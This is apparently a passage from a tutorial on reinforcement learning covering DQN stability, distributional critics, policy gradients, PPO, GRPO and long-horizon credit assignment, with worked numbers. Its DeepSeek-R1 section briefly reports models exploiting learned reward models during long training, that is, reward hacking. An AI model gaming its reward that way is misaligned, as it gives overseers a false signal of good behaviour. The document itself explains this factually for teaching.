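Replay makes one part of the triad worse, because the stored moves come from older policies. DQN's success was therefore a puzzle, so van Hasselt and colleagues tested 336 variants of it on 57 Atari games, three times each. They limited rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 and any larger estimate had to be wrong.

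The value estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but in many runs they rose far beyond 100, often past a million, before falling back to plausible levels. How often this happened depended on which network selected the next action and which estimated its value.

| Network that chooses the next action | Network that values it | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Current (plain Q-learning) | 61% |
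| Older copy | Current | 33% |
| Older copy | Older copy (as in DQN) | Among the two lowest |
| Current | Older copy (double Q-learning) | Among the two lowest |

The 33% variant reduces overestimation but bootstraps from the network being trained, so the comparison suggests that each remedy helps on its own. Impossible values were rarer when the target included several actual rewards before the estimate, and more common when replay strongly favoured surprising moves, which makes the data more off-policy. Larger networks were less stable, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought a more flexible network would behave more like a table. Each run lasted only about 20 million frames, so the experiment was a better test of stability than of final performance.

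### What newer value-based agents do differently

Replay buffers and target networks are still common. The Atari baseline in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores a million moves and copies its target network every 10,000 decisions. The larger changes since DQN are in how the network represents values and keeps its internal numbers under control.

Many agents now predict a range of possible returns with a probability for each. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as widely adopted and cites SimbaV2 and BRC, two agents that control simulated bodies, as examples. The designer fixes a list of values, and the network assigns a probability to each. If the values are 0, 5 and 10 and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the estimate is 6.5, the average of the values weighted by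 their probabilities.

To build a target from this prediction with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent first moves the three values to 1, 5.5 and 10. When a moved value falls between two of the original values, the agent splits its probability between them. The original values then have probabilities of 0.16, 0.31 and 0.53, and their weighted average is 6.85, which equals 1 + 0.9 × 6.5. The network learns to match these probabilities, as it would in a classification task.

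Training on probabilities limits the damage from a bad target. With an ordinary squared error, a target that is wrong by a million produces an enormous correction. A classification error (cross-entropy) compares probabilities, which cannot differ by more than 1. The estimate also cannot leave the range of listed values, so the designer has to choose a range wide enough for the real returns. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) tested its method without the classification loss and found that the loss was crucial.

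The other widespread change is normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. In the two-state example, the problem arises because the second state's number is twice as large as the first's. If rescaling made the two equal, both states would have the value w, the target would be 0.9w, and w would shrink towards 0. Rescaling also removes information about size, so it would be a poor choice if the two states had different true values and differed only in the size of their numbers.

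Most of the evidence on normalisation comes from critics, which are value networks that help to train a separate policy. In robot simulations for *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a critic without normalisation failed almost entirely at inserting a peg, while two kinds of normalisation both worked well, with little difference between them. Normalisation helped less for the method in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*, which learns from its current policy's data. This fits the theory of the triad, since on-policy data remove one of the ingredients.

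Normalisation has not fully solved the problem of large networks. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately, as the most important design element for critics of ordinary size. For much larger critics, a better architecture or a better training scheme was not enough alone, and combining them gave the best results.

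Some agents do without the target network that stabilises DQN. One is CrossQ, which *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) builds on. CrossQ uses wider layers and batch normalisation, which rescales each example using statistics from the whole training batch. Batch normalisation needs care here because the stored actions come from old policies and the actions in the targets come from the current one, so their statistics differ.

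Streaming agents learn from each move as it arrives, without a replay buffer. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) compares them with DQN after 40 million frames, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester's score. On the game Assault, DQN scored 0.78 and a basic streaming agent scored 0.21. Adjusting the streaming agent's updates and training it to also predict its own future internal representations of the game raised its score to 3.26. On Alien, both DQN and the improved streaming agent remained far below human level, scoring 0.08 and 0.15.

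Small changes to the network's output can also help. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) adds a final layer, with no trainable parameters, that amplifies the average of a state's action values. With this layer, when the agent learns that one action is better than expected, it also raises its estimates for the state's other actions, which usually lead to much the same future. The layer sped up learning across 57 Atari games.

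The strongest recent result on hard Atari games comes from Wayfarer, an agent that learns values for multi-step skills as well as for single joystick moves. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) introduced it. Wayfarer discovers its skills without using the game's score, by learning to increase or decrease features of the game that change slowly. One network learns these features, another learns a skill for increasing each feature and a skill for decreasing it, and a main network learns when a skill is worth more than a single move.

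Wayfarer keeps DQN's replay buffer and target network, as well as double Q-learning and several later improvements, and predicts the spread of possible returns. It learns values on a compressed scale, close to a square root, instead of clipping rewards. On this scale, 100 becomes about 9 and 10,000 becomes about 99.

Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten games that had resisted earlier agents, with 200 million frames and five runs per game. It beat the older value-based agents Rainbow and IQN and matched the model-based DreamerV3, which collects experience from several copies of a game at once. In shorter tests with three runs per game, the skills multiplied the median score by about 2.5 and the mean by 1.2. The benefit therefore varied a lot between games.

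Wayfarer's median score on the ten games was 0.69 of the human level. *Learning to Play* notes that a system from 2020 had already succeeded on 57 Atari games by using a controller to adjust how it learned each one. Wayfarer tests what one agent can learn from a single stream of play with the same settings for every game. Under those conditions, neither Wayfarer nor the three agents it was compared with scored above zero on Pitfall!, a jungle adventure game.

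## Improving the policy directly

Policy-based methods train a policy directly, whereas value-based agents such as DQN have no separate policy to train. The policy is often a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the average return.

### Reasons to adjust the policy itself

Q-learning can easily pick the action with the highest estimate when a game has a handful of joystick moves. But a robot arm can apply any torque within a range, so Q-learning would have to search infinitely many actions at every move and again for every training target. Zhang and Stone, in *Policy Gradient Methods*, give this as a reason to represent the policy directly. A policy network can output the centre and spread of a bell curve from which the arm draws its torque.

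The policy may also be simpler than the values. On the five squares, the best policy is "move right" everywhere, while a Q table needs eight roughly correct numbers. In such cases, a policy-based method typically learns faster and finds a better policy, according to lecture slides by Kang.

Some tasks also call for deliberate randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the move with the highest estimated value becomes predictable, whereas a policy can play each move with probability one third.

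### Deriving the policy gradient

Let θ be the policy's adjustable numbers and J the average return over the episodes the policy produces. The gradient of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J rises as each number in θ increases. Changing each number by a small amount proportional to its entry in ∇J raises J fastest.

Here τ is an episode, p(τ) is its probability under the current policy and R(τ) is its return. The gradient follows in four steps.

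1. The average return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of probability times return: J = Σ p(τ)R(τ).
2. Changing θ makes some episodes more likely and others less likely, but the return of any given episode stays the same. So ∇J = Σ ∇p(τ)R(τ).
3. By a rule of calculus, ∇log p(τ) = ∇p(τ)/p(τ), so p(τ)∇log p(τ) can replace ∇p(τ). This gives ∇J = Σ p(τ)R(τ)∇log p(τ), an average in which each episode counts as often as it occurs. The agent can therefore estimate it by acting and averaging.
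4. The probability of an episode is a long product: the chance of the starting state, then, for every step, the policy's probability of the action and the environment's probability of the next state. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so all the others have a slope of zero and drop out.

With π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the result is:

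∇J = average of R(τ) × [∇log π(a₀|s₀) + ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + …]

The transition probabilities have dropped out, which is why the method needs no model. Suppose the robot chooses to move right with probability θ, on a slippery floor where the move succeeds 80% of the time. It then advances with probability 0.8θ, whose logarithm is log θ + log 0.8. The slope of this with respect to θ is 1/θ, whatever the slip rate. The slip rate still affects learning, because it influences which episodes the robot goes through and what they return, but the robot never has to know it.

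### One REINFORCE update

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of algorithms based on this idea, called REINFORCE. After each episode, the basic version adds to each policy parameter the product of the step size, the return, and the slope of the log-probability of the agent's actions with respect to that parameter.

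Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B, and keeps a numerical preference for each, both starting at 0. The softmax formula makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference, so both actions start at 50%. The agent samples A and receives a reward of 1, and the step size is 0.2.

For a softmax, the slope of log π(A) with respect to A's preference is 1 − π(A), and its slope with respect to B's preference is −π(B). Here those slopes are 0.5 and −0.5. A's preference rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and B's falls by 0.1. A's new probability is e^0.1/(e^0.1 + e^−0.1), or about 55%.

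The agent raised A's probability without knowing what B would have earned. If B had earned more, later samples of B would have to correct the mistake. The size of the increase also depends on how the policy stores its preferences. If the policy stored a single number for the gap between A and B, the same step size would have raised A's probability only to 52.5%.

### Baselines, advantage and the critic

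REINFORCE is noisy because it scales each action's update by one sampled return. Suppose action A always earns 1, action B always earns 0, and the agent picks each half the time. Sampling A raises A's preference by 0.1, while sampling B changes nothing because REINFORCE multiplies the update by a return of 0. The average change in A's preference is 0.05.

Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from every return leaves the average update unchanged and, in this example, removes the noise completely. Sampling A gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and sampling B gives 0.2 × (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.05.

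The difference is larger if every return is 100 higher, so that A earns 101 and B earns 100. Without a baseline, a single sample of A raises its preference by about 10 and lowers B's by as much, which puts A's probability above 99.99%. A single sample of B would do nearly the same for B, although B is worse. With a baseline of 100.5, both updates are the same as before.

Subtracting a baseline from the return does not change the average gradient estimate, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. When θ changes, the gains and losses in probability cancel, so the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a baseline that is the same for every action. The baseline may therefore depend on the state, but not on the sampled action.

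The same fact lets the agent ignore rewards that came before an action. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching page on policy optimisation, explains that earlier rewards have no bearing on how good an action was, and that including them adds terms that average zero but still vary from episode to episode. The agent can therefore replace R(τ) with the return from the action onwards and get an equally good estimate from fewer episodes.

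The usual baseline is the state value V(s). Subtracting it from the action value Q(s, a) gives the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. For the robot that flips a coin before every move, square 2 has a value of 4.72. Moving right from there is worth 6.41 and moving left 3.02, so the advantages are +1.69 and −1.69.

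An agent without a model has to learn V, which leads to actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that the agent learns alongside it, usually by TD learning. TD learning corrects V(s) using the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s), and the actor uses the same difference as its estimate of the advantage. When the coin-flipping robot moves from square 2 to square 3, an accurate critic gives an estimate of 0 + 0.9 × 7.12 − 4.72 = 1.69.

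The agent can rely on the critic to different degrees. If it uses the full return and only subtracts V(s), a bad critic makes the updates noisier but leaves their average correct. If V(s′) replaces the rest of the return, the noise falls, but the critic's errors bias the updates. Generalised advantage estimation, a common method, sets this balance with a number λ from 0 (rely on the critic after one step) to 1 (use the full return).

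### PPO and the clipped objective

The policy gradient is calculated for the current policy, so the data are slightly out of date after one update. Collecting new episodes for every small step is wasteful, but OpenAI warns that continuing to train on the same batch usually makes the policy worse, because the quantity being optimised no longer tracks the return.

One remedy is to limit how far the policy may move before the agent collects new data. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) does this by constraining the difference between the old and new policies, but this constraint is complicated to compute. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a simpler mechanism in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, and their method, PPO, became one of the most widely used in the field.

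PPO starts from the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one. Multiplying that ratio by the advantage gives an objective that rises when good actions become more likely, but nothing in it stops the ratio from growing. PPO therefore also computes a version in which the ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and uses whichever of the two results is lower:

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

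The table shows the objective for an action that started at 50%, with ε = 0.2.

| New probability | Ratio | Objective if the advantage is +1 | Objective if the advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 | −1.4 |

For a good action, the objective stops rising once the probability reaches 60%, so training gains nothing by raising it further on the same batch. For a bad action, the objective stops rising once the probability falls to 40%. Taking the minimum also lets training correct mistakes. If a good action's probability has dropped to 30%, the objective is the unclipped 0.6, which still increases as the probability rises.

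The clip removes the incentive to raise an action's probability past 60%, but updates for other states can still push it higher because all states share the same network parameters. At the first step, when every ratio is 1, PPO's update is the ordinary policy gradient.

Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. Without any limit the score was −0.39, worse than random, mainly because of a very poor result on one task, a running robot called HalfCheetah. Penalising the difference between the policies, instead of clipping, scored at most 0.74. The tasks needed little computation and the networks were tiny, so the order of the close scores matters less than the poor result without a limit.

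### GRPO and the missing critic

A language model is already a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the model outputs a probability for every token. A reward usually arrives only when the answer is complete. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, notes that training normally uses γ = 1, so the reward for a long answer is not discounted.

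PPO is expensive in this setting because the critic is typically another network about as large as the language model. The critic's job is also hard. It has to predict, token by token, whether an unfinished answer will turn out right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline:

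advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantage applies to every token of the answer, including any mistaken steps in a correct one. GRPO keeps PPO's clip and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

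Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes more weight.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

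The group average includes the answer being evaluated, so it breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action. A related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, averages only the other answers. A correct answer then has a baseline of 1/7 and an advantage of 0.86, and a wrong one has a baseline of 2/7 and an advantage of −0.29. These advantages are 8/7 times the ones computed from the group average, 0.75 and −0.25, so including the answer in its own baseline only shrinks the update slightly. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because it changes how much different questions count relative to each other.

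*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when PPO's λ was 0.95, a common default. It came close when λ was 1, the setting that relies least on the critic's predictions partway through an answer. GRPO's advantage there was therefore mostly that it needed less memory and tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1

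In January 2025, DeepSeek described two reasoning models it had trained with GRPO. For R1-Zero, it applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, without first training it on worked examples.

The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward required a mathematics answer to match the reference answer or a program to pass test cases. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between two markers before answering. DeepSeek did not reward the reasoning itself. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check, and it avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

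Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for secondary school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer of 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and scores and answer lengths both jumped then, so the reward did not cause all of the increase in either.

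V3's training text may have included the 2024 AIME questions, because it runs to July 2024, after the test was held. DeepSeek removed text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but acknowledged that this would miss paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad, which was held after the cutoff, is better evidence that the gain was real.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then used GRPO with an added reward for staying in one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from an earlier version. The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 steps, because using them for longer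 led to reward hacking.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

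The final model matched OpenAI's o1 on AIME (79.2%) and scored about twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 (39.2%), which had the same base model but conventional fine-tuning. It followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but its scores on the olympiad and GPQA stayed below R1-Zero's. DeepSeek estimated that training both models cost $294,000, at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That excludes the cost of the base model. The base model supplied much of the ability, since GRPO could reinforce correct answers only if the model sometimes found them.

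The PPO clip can also be loose when training a language model. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10. The lower limit is then −9, which has no effect because the ratio is never negative, and the upper limit allows a token to become 11 times as likely. DeepSeek found that a small ε cut off learning for too many tokens, while a large one risked instability.

Open projects since then have kept the basic method and changed the details. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released QwQ-32B, a much smaller reasoning model also trained with reinforcement learning. DAPO, an open-source training system from the same year, replaces questions whose answers all receive the same score. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), penalties for drifting from a reference model have become less common as developers have moved to automatic checks, and many developers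 turn the penalties off entirely. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the clip, which it describes as an approximation of TRPO's constraint that takes little computation.

### Value-based and policy-based learning compared

Value-based methods are in principle more data-efficient than PPO because they can replay old moves, while PPO makes a few passes over each batch and then discards it. In practice, the gap can be small. Across 49 Atari games, PPO earned the highest average reward over all of training in 30, against 18 for ACER, an actor-critic method that replays stored experience. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19.

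A policy gradient method that uses actual returns avoids the runaway value estimates that the deadly triad can cause, but an oversized update can ruin the policy, which then collects the next batch of data. The policy can also settle too early, since an action whose probability has fallen close to zero is rarely tried again. To counter this, PPO implementations often add a small bonus for keeping the policy random.

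In 2017 Schulman and colleagues wrote that Q-learning with neural networks failed on many simple problems and was poorly understood. Normalisation and classification losses have since made value learning far more dependable. Many of the agents that use these techniques are actor-critic methods that train a policy on replayed data, so value-based and policy-based methods are no longer clearly separate.

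Policy-based methods have clear advantages for language models. A model trained on text already outputs token probabilities, which a policy gradient adjusts, whereas Q-learning would need an estimated return for every token at every position. Q-learning would also take the highest of tens of thousands of noisy estimates, which makes overestimation worse. In the earlier example with errors of plus or minus 1, the average overestimate would grow from 0.5 with two actions to almost exactly 1 with a thousand.

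Fresh data also seem to matter more here than the efficiency of reusing old data. *DeepSeekMath* fine-tuned a small model on correct answers drawn from either its starting version or its current version. Both methods did equally well early on, but training on the current model's answers did clearly better later, when the model had changed more from its starting version.

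## Assigning credit over long sequences of actions

Both value-based and policy-based agents may receive a reward long after the actions that earned it. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. It gets harder with a longer horizon, the number of steps over which the agent must connect actions with their consequences. The robot on the five squares has a horizon of four moves. A simulated humanoid crossing a large maze may need thousands of steps, and a language model researching a question may run dozens of searches before it answers.

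### How far ahead the discount factor reaches

The discount factor, γ, is the first limit on an agent's horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight, so an agent that maximised its discounted return perfectly would prefer a reward of 1 now to a reward of 23,000 in 1,000 steps. Some researchers would deliberately make an agent short-sighted as a safeguard. More often, designers accept a short horizon because raising γ makes learning noisier and slower.

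| γ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Typical variation in the return | Rounds of value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003% | almost 0 | 2.3 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.004% | 7.1 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 37% | 22 | 6,905 |
| 0.9999 | 99% | 90% | 71 | 69,075 |

The fourth column gives the standard deviation of the return in a never-ending task where each step's reward varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The last column gives the number of rounds that guarantee an error of 10 shrinks to below 0.01 when the agent has a model. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) attributes the slowdown to the number of states that reward information must reach, which grows as γ approaches 1. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes discounting as a compromise that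 reduces the variation in returns but biases the objective, since the agent no longer maximises the total reward.

The best discount factor also depends on the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents learned to adjust the settings of a search algorithm while it ran. With two of the reward functions, higher discount factors gave better results on larger problems. With a shifted reward, higher discount factors tended to give worse results, and agents learned most reliably with the default of 0.99.

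### Multi-step returns and the λ-weighted average

One-step TD learning moves reward information back by one step per update, while Monte Carlo estimation uses the whole return and picks up all its noise. An n-step return lies between them. It adds up n actual rewards and then bootstraps from the value estimate of the state reached:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With a goal 100 moves away, ten-step returns would carry the reward back to the starting square in ten runs instead of 100.

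The λ-return averages all the n-step returns, so the agent doesn't have to choose one n. It gives the n-step return a weight of (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ and the full return the remaining weight. Suppose the robot starts with all its estimates at zero and walks straight to square 4. With λ = 0.5, the one-, two- and three-step returns from square 0 have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the full return has the remaining 0.125. The first three returns are zero because they contain no reward and bootstrap from zero. The full return is 7.29, so the λ-return is 0.125 × 7.29, or about 0.91, while the one-step target is 0.

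Generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the same weighting to advantages. It starts from the one-step differences δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) and adds them up with weights that shrink by γλ at each step:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the robot that flips a coin before every move has an exact critic, and all four flips come up "right". The differences for the four moves are 0.27, 0.89, 1.69 and 2.88. The table shows the advantage of the first move for different values of λ.

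| λ | Estimated advantage of the first move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 |
| 0.95 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 4.54 |

The correct answer is 0.27. A larger λ gives the first move credit for the three lucky flips that followed it. Good and bad luck cancel out over many episodes, so with an exact critic every λ gives the right answer on average, but larger values give noisier estimates. When the critic is wrong, a small λ passes the critic's errors directly into the policy.

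With γ = 0.99 and the common setting λ = 0.95, the weights fall below 1% after about 75 steps. Credit that has to travel further back must pass through the critic's estimates, so the critic's long-range accuracy matters a great deal.

### Why one-step errors add up

*Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation of how errors build up along a chain of states, s₀ to s_H. The derivation assumes that every move has a fixed result, there is no discounting, and the agent knows the final value exactly.

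1. Let Qₜ be the critic's estimate at step t. Its one-step error is eₜ = Qₜ − rₜ − Qₜ₊₁, the gap that TD training tries to close.
2. The correct values have no such gap. The correct value at step t is rₜ plus the correct value at step t + 1.
3. Let εₜ be the estimate minus the correct value. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives eₜ = εₜ − εₜ₊₁, or εₜ = eₜ + εₜ₊₁.
4. Applying this repeatedly up to the end, where the error is zero, gives εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_H₋₁.

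The error in a state's value therefore equals the sum of the one-step errors from that state onward. If the robot, without discounting, estimates its four squares at 10.4, 10.3, 10.2 and 10.1 when all are worth 10, each one-step error is 0.1, but the estimate for the starting square is off by 0.4.

The sum grows more slowly when the errors cancel. If they are random, weakly correlated and average zero, the typical error at the start is the square root of the product of H and the mean squared one-step error. Over 10,000 steps with a mean squared error of 0.01, it is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10. If every error were 0.1 with the same sign, the total would be 1,000. Xu and colleagues point out that errors can share a sign when every reward is negative and the critic's estimates lean towards zero. The errors vanish in a fully converged table, so the problem arises because networks never fit their targets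 perfectly.

A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the values are right. Discounting limits the error, which in this example would level off at about 0.7 at γ = 0.99. But a reward of 1 at the end of the 10,000 steps would then be worth less than 10⁻⁴³ at the start.

Multi-step returns shorten the chain, because n-step targets need only H/n links. But the rewards in between come from recorded actions, which may be worse than those the current policy would choose. In its seven-move episode, the robot bumped into the wall, moved right from square 0, stepped back, and then walked to square 4. The first move right is worth 7.29, but its recorded return was only 5.90 because the robot then stepped back. The step back was worth 1.54 less than the best move, and discounting that loss by one step gives the 1.39 difference.

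Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in one approximate formula:

(error at the start)² ≈ (H/n) × L + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

L is the mean squared training error, and A is the average amount by which a recorded action is worse than the policy's own. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second grows because each n-step target includes n − 1 recorded actions without correcting for them, and their shortfalls add up instead of canceling. The table applies the formula to 10,000 steps with L = 0.01.

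| Steps per target (n) | All recorded actions optimal | Each worse by 0.001 | Each worse by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 50 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | 99 |

Ten-step returns cut the error to about 3.2 if the recorded actions are optimal, but only to about 9.5 if each action is worse than optimal by 0.001. If each is worse by 0.01, any multi-step return increases the error. The formula is a rough guide because it treats L as the same for every n and ignores interactions between the two terms. It still explains why no single n suits every task, or even every step of one task, since some recorded actions are good and others are not.

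### The combination lock and a billion recorded steps

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether this happens in practice with a combination lock. The lock is a line of states, each with one action that moves the agent a step forward and another that sends it back to the start. The agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the end, which requires knowing the right action in every state. They trained one version of DQN with one-step targets and another with 64-step targets, on locks with 256 to 4,096 states.

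The one-step version deteriorated faster as the lock grew longer. Its one-step errors were similar to those of the 64-step version, but its values were much less accurate. The error in its values grew with distance from the end, as the derivation predicts. A larger network, a lower learning rate or a slower-changing target network made little or no difference.

Park and colleagues then asked whether enough data would solve the problem on harder tasks. The four simulated robot tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles with a robot arm, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The agents trained offline, on fixed sets of recorded experience ranging from one million to one billion steps. To remove other difficulties, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and used a recording method that was good enough for near-perfect results with fewer objects.

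None of four standard methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion steps, and all failed completely on the cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100%. Park and colleagues then enlarged the networks up to 35 times, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance sometimes stalled or got worse. They couldn't rule out that an even larger network with a lower learning rate would do better, but they judged that impractical.

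Shortening the horizon worked much better, and Park and colleagues separated two ways of doing it. One is to shorten the value horizon, which is the number of times the critic bootstraps between the start and the goal. Replacing one-step targets with n-step returns, with no other changes, substantially improved results on many of the tasks.

The policy horizon concerns how hard it is to choose an action when the goal is far away. In a maze, for example, the right first step depends on the layout of the whole maze. A hierarchical policy splits this decision between a high-level policy, which chooses a nearby subgoal, and a low-level policy, which chooses the actions that reach it. The split helped a lot even when both levels only imitated the recorded behaviour and did not learn from reward, though it helped on different tasks than n-step returns did. On the cube tasks, no method without a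 hierarchy scored meaningfully above zero.

Their own method, SHARSA, shortens both horizons. It learns from the recordings which states tend to follow n steps later, samples several as candidate subgoals, and picks the one with the highest estimated value. A low-level policy trained by imitation then moves towards it. The high-level critic bootstraps only once per subgoal, so with subgoals 50 steps apart, a 4,000-step maze becomes a chain of 80 estimates. SHARSA (counting a variant that also selects low-level actions by value) was the only method that made real progress on all four tasks, but it did not master all of them. It assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal between one subgoal and the next. Using two levels also only postpones the accumulation of errors, which would return with a horizon 100 times longer.

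### Using long recordings without copying their mistakes

Two methods from 2026 try to get the benefit of multi-step returns without the blame for later mistakes.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) uses the fact that acting optimally from now on can't be worse on average than repeating the recorded actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards. A recorded return is therefore a lower bound on the best achievable value. The method keeps the ordinary one-step target and adds a penalty when an estimate falls below such a bound. In the robot's episode, the penalty would push an estimate of 3 for moving right from square 0 up towards 5.90. It would leave an estimate of 7.29 alone, whereas a multi-step return would pull it down to 5.90. A second penalty pushes an estimate down if it implies that the agent could do better by following the recording first than by acting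 optimally from the start.

On the giant humanoid maze, where reward depends only on reaching the goal, one-step learning solved none of the five tasks. The best n-step return used n = 4 and reached 38.4%, while n = 64 reached 6.1%. Long-Horizon Q-learning with 64-step recordings reached 75.7%. Rewards in this maze are never positive, so no correct value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs, however, the one-step critic's average value rose above zero and kept growing, in some cases beyond 900. Long-Horizon Q-learning's values stayed in the valid range.

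The bound holds only on average, which is a weakness when the environment is random. If a sequence of moves earns a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, it is worth 5, but every recording of a lucky run makes it look worth at least 10. Abraham and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the robots' actions, and their method still matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level.

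Xu and colleagues' Horizon-Scalable Q-learning uses the critic to set the length of each multi-step return. At each recorded action, it samples a few alternative actions, four in the main tests, from a model of the recorded behaviour. If the critic's value for the recorded action is at least as high as its value for the best alternative, the return continues through that action. Otherwise the return stops and bootstraps there.

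The new method was first tested on combination locks, using recordings with and without deliberate mistakes. On clean data, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states, while 64-step returns avoided this growth. With any wrong actions in the data, the 64-step critic broke down, and the new method had the lowest error at every length.

On six groups of simulated robot tasks, the method succeeded 74% of the time after offline and online training, compared with 62% for Long-Horizon Q-learning and 49% for the best conventional method, which used eight-step returns. Without the check on each action, the method did worst of all on average. About 77% of its targets covered only one step, and none covered more than six of the 16 available. The method seems to help by extending the right few targets.

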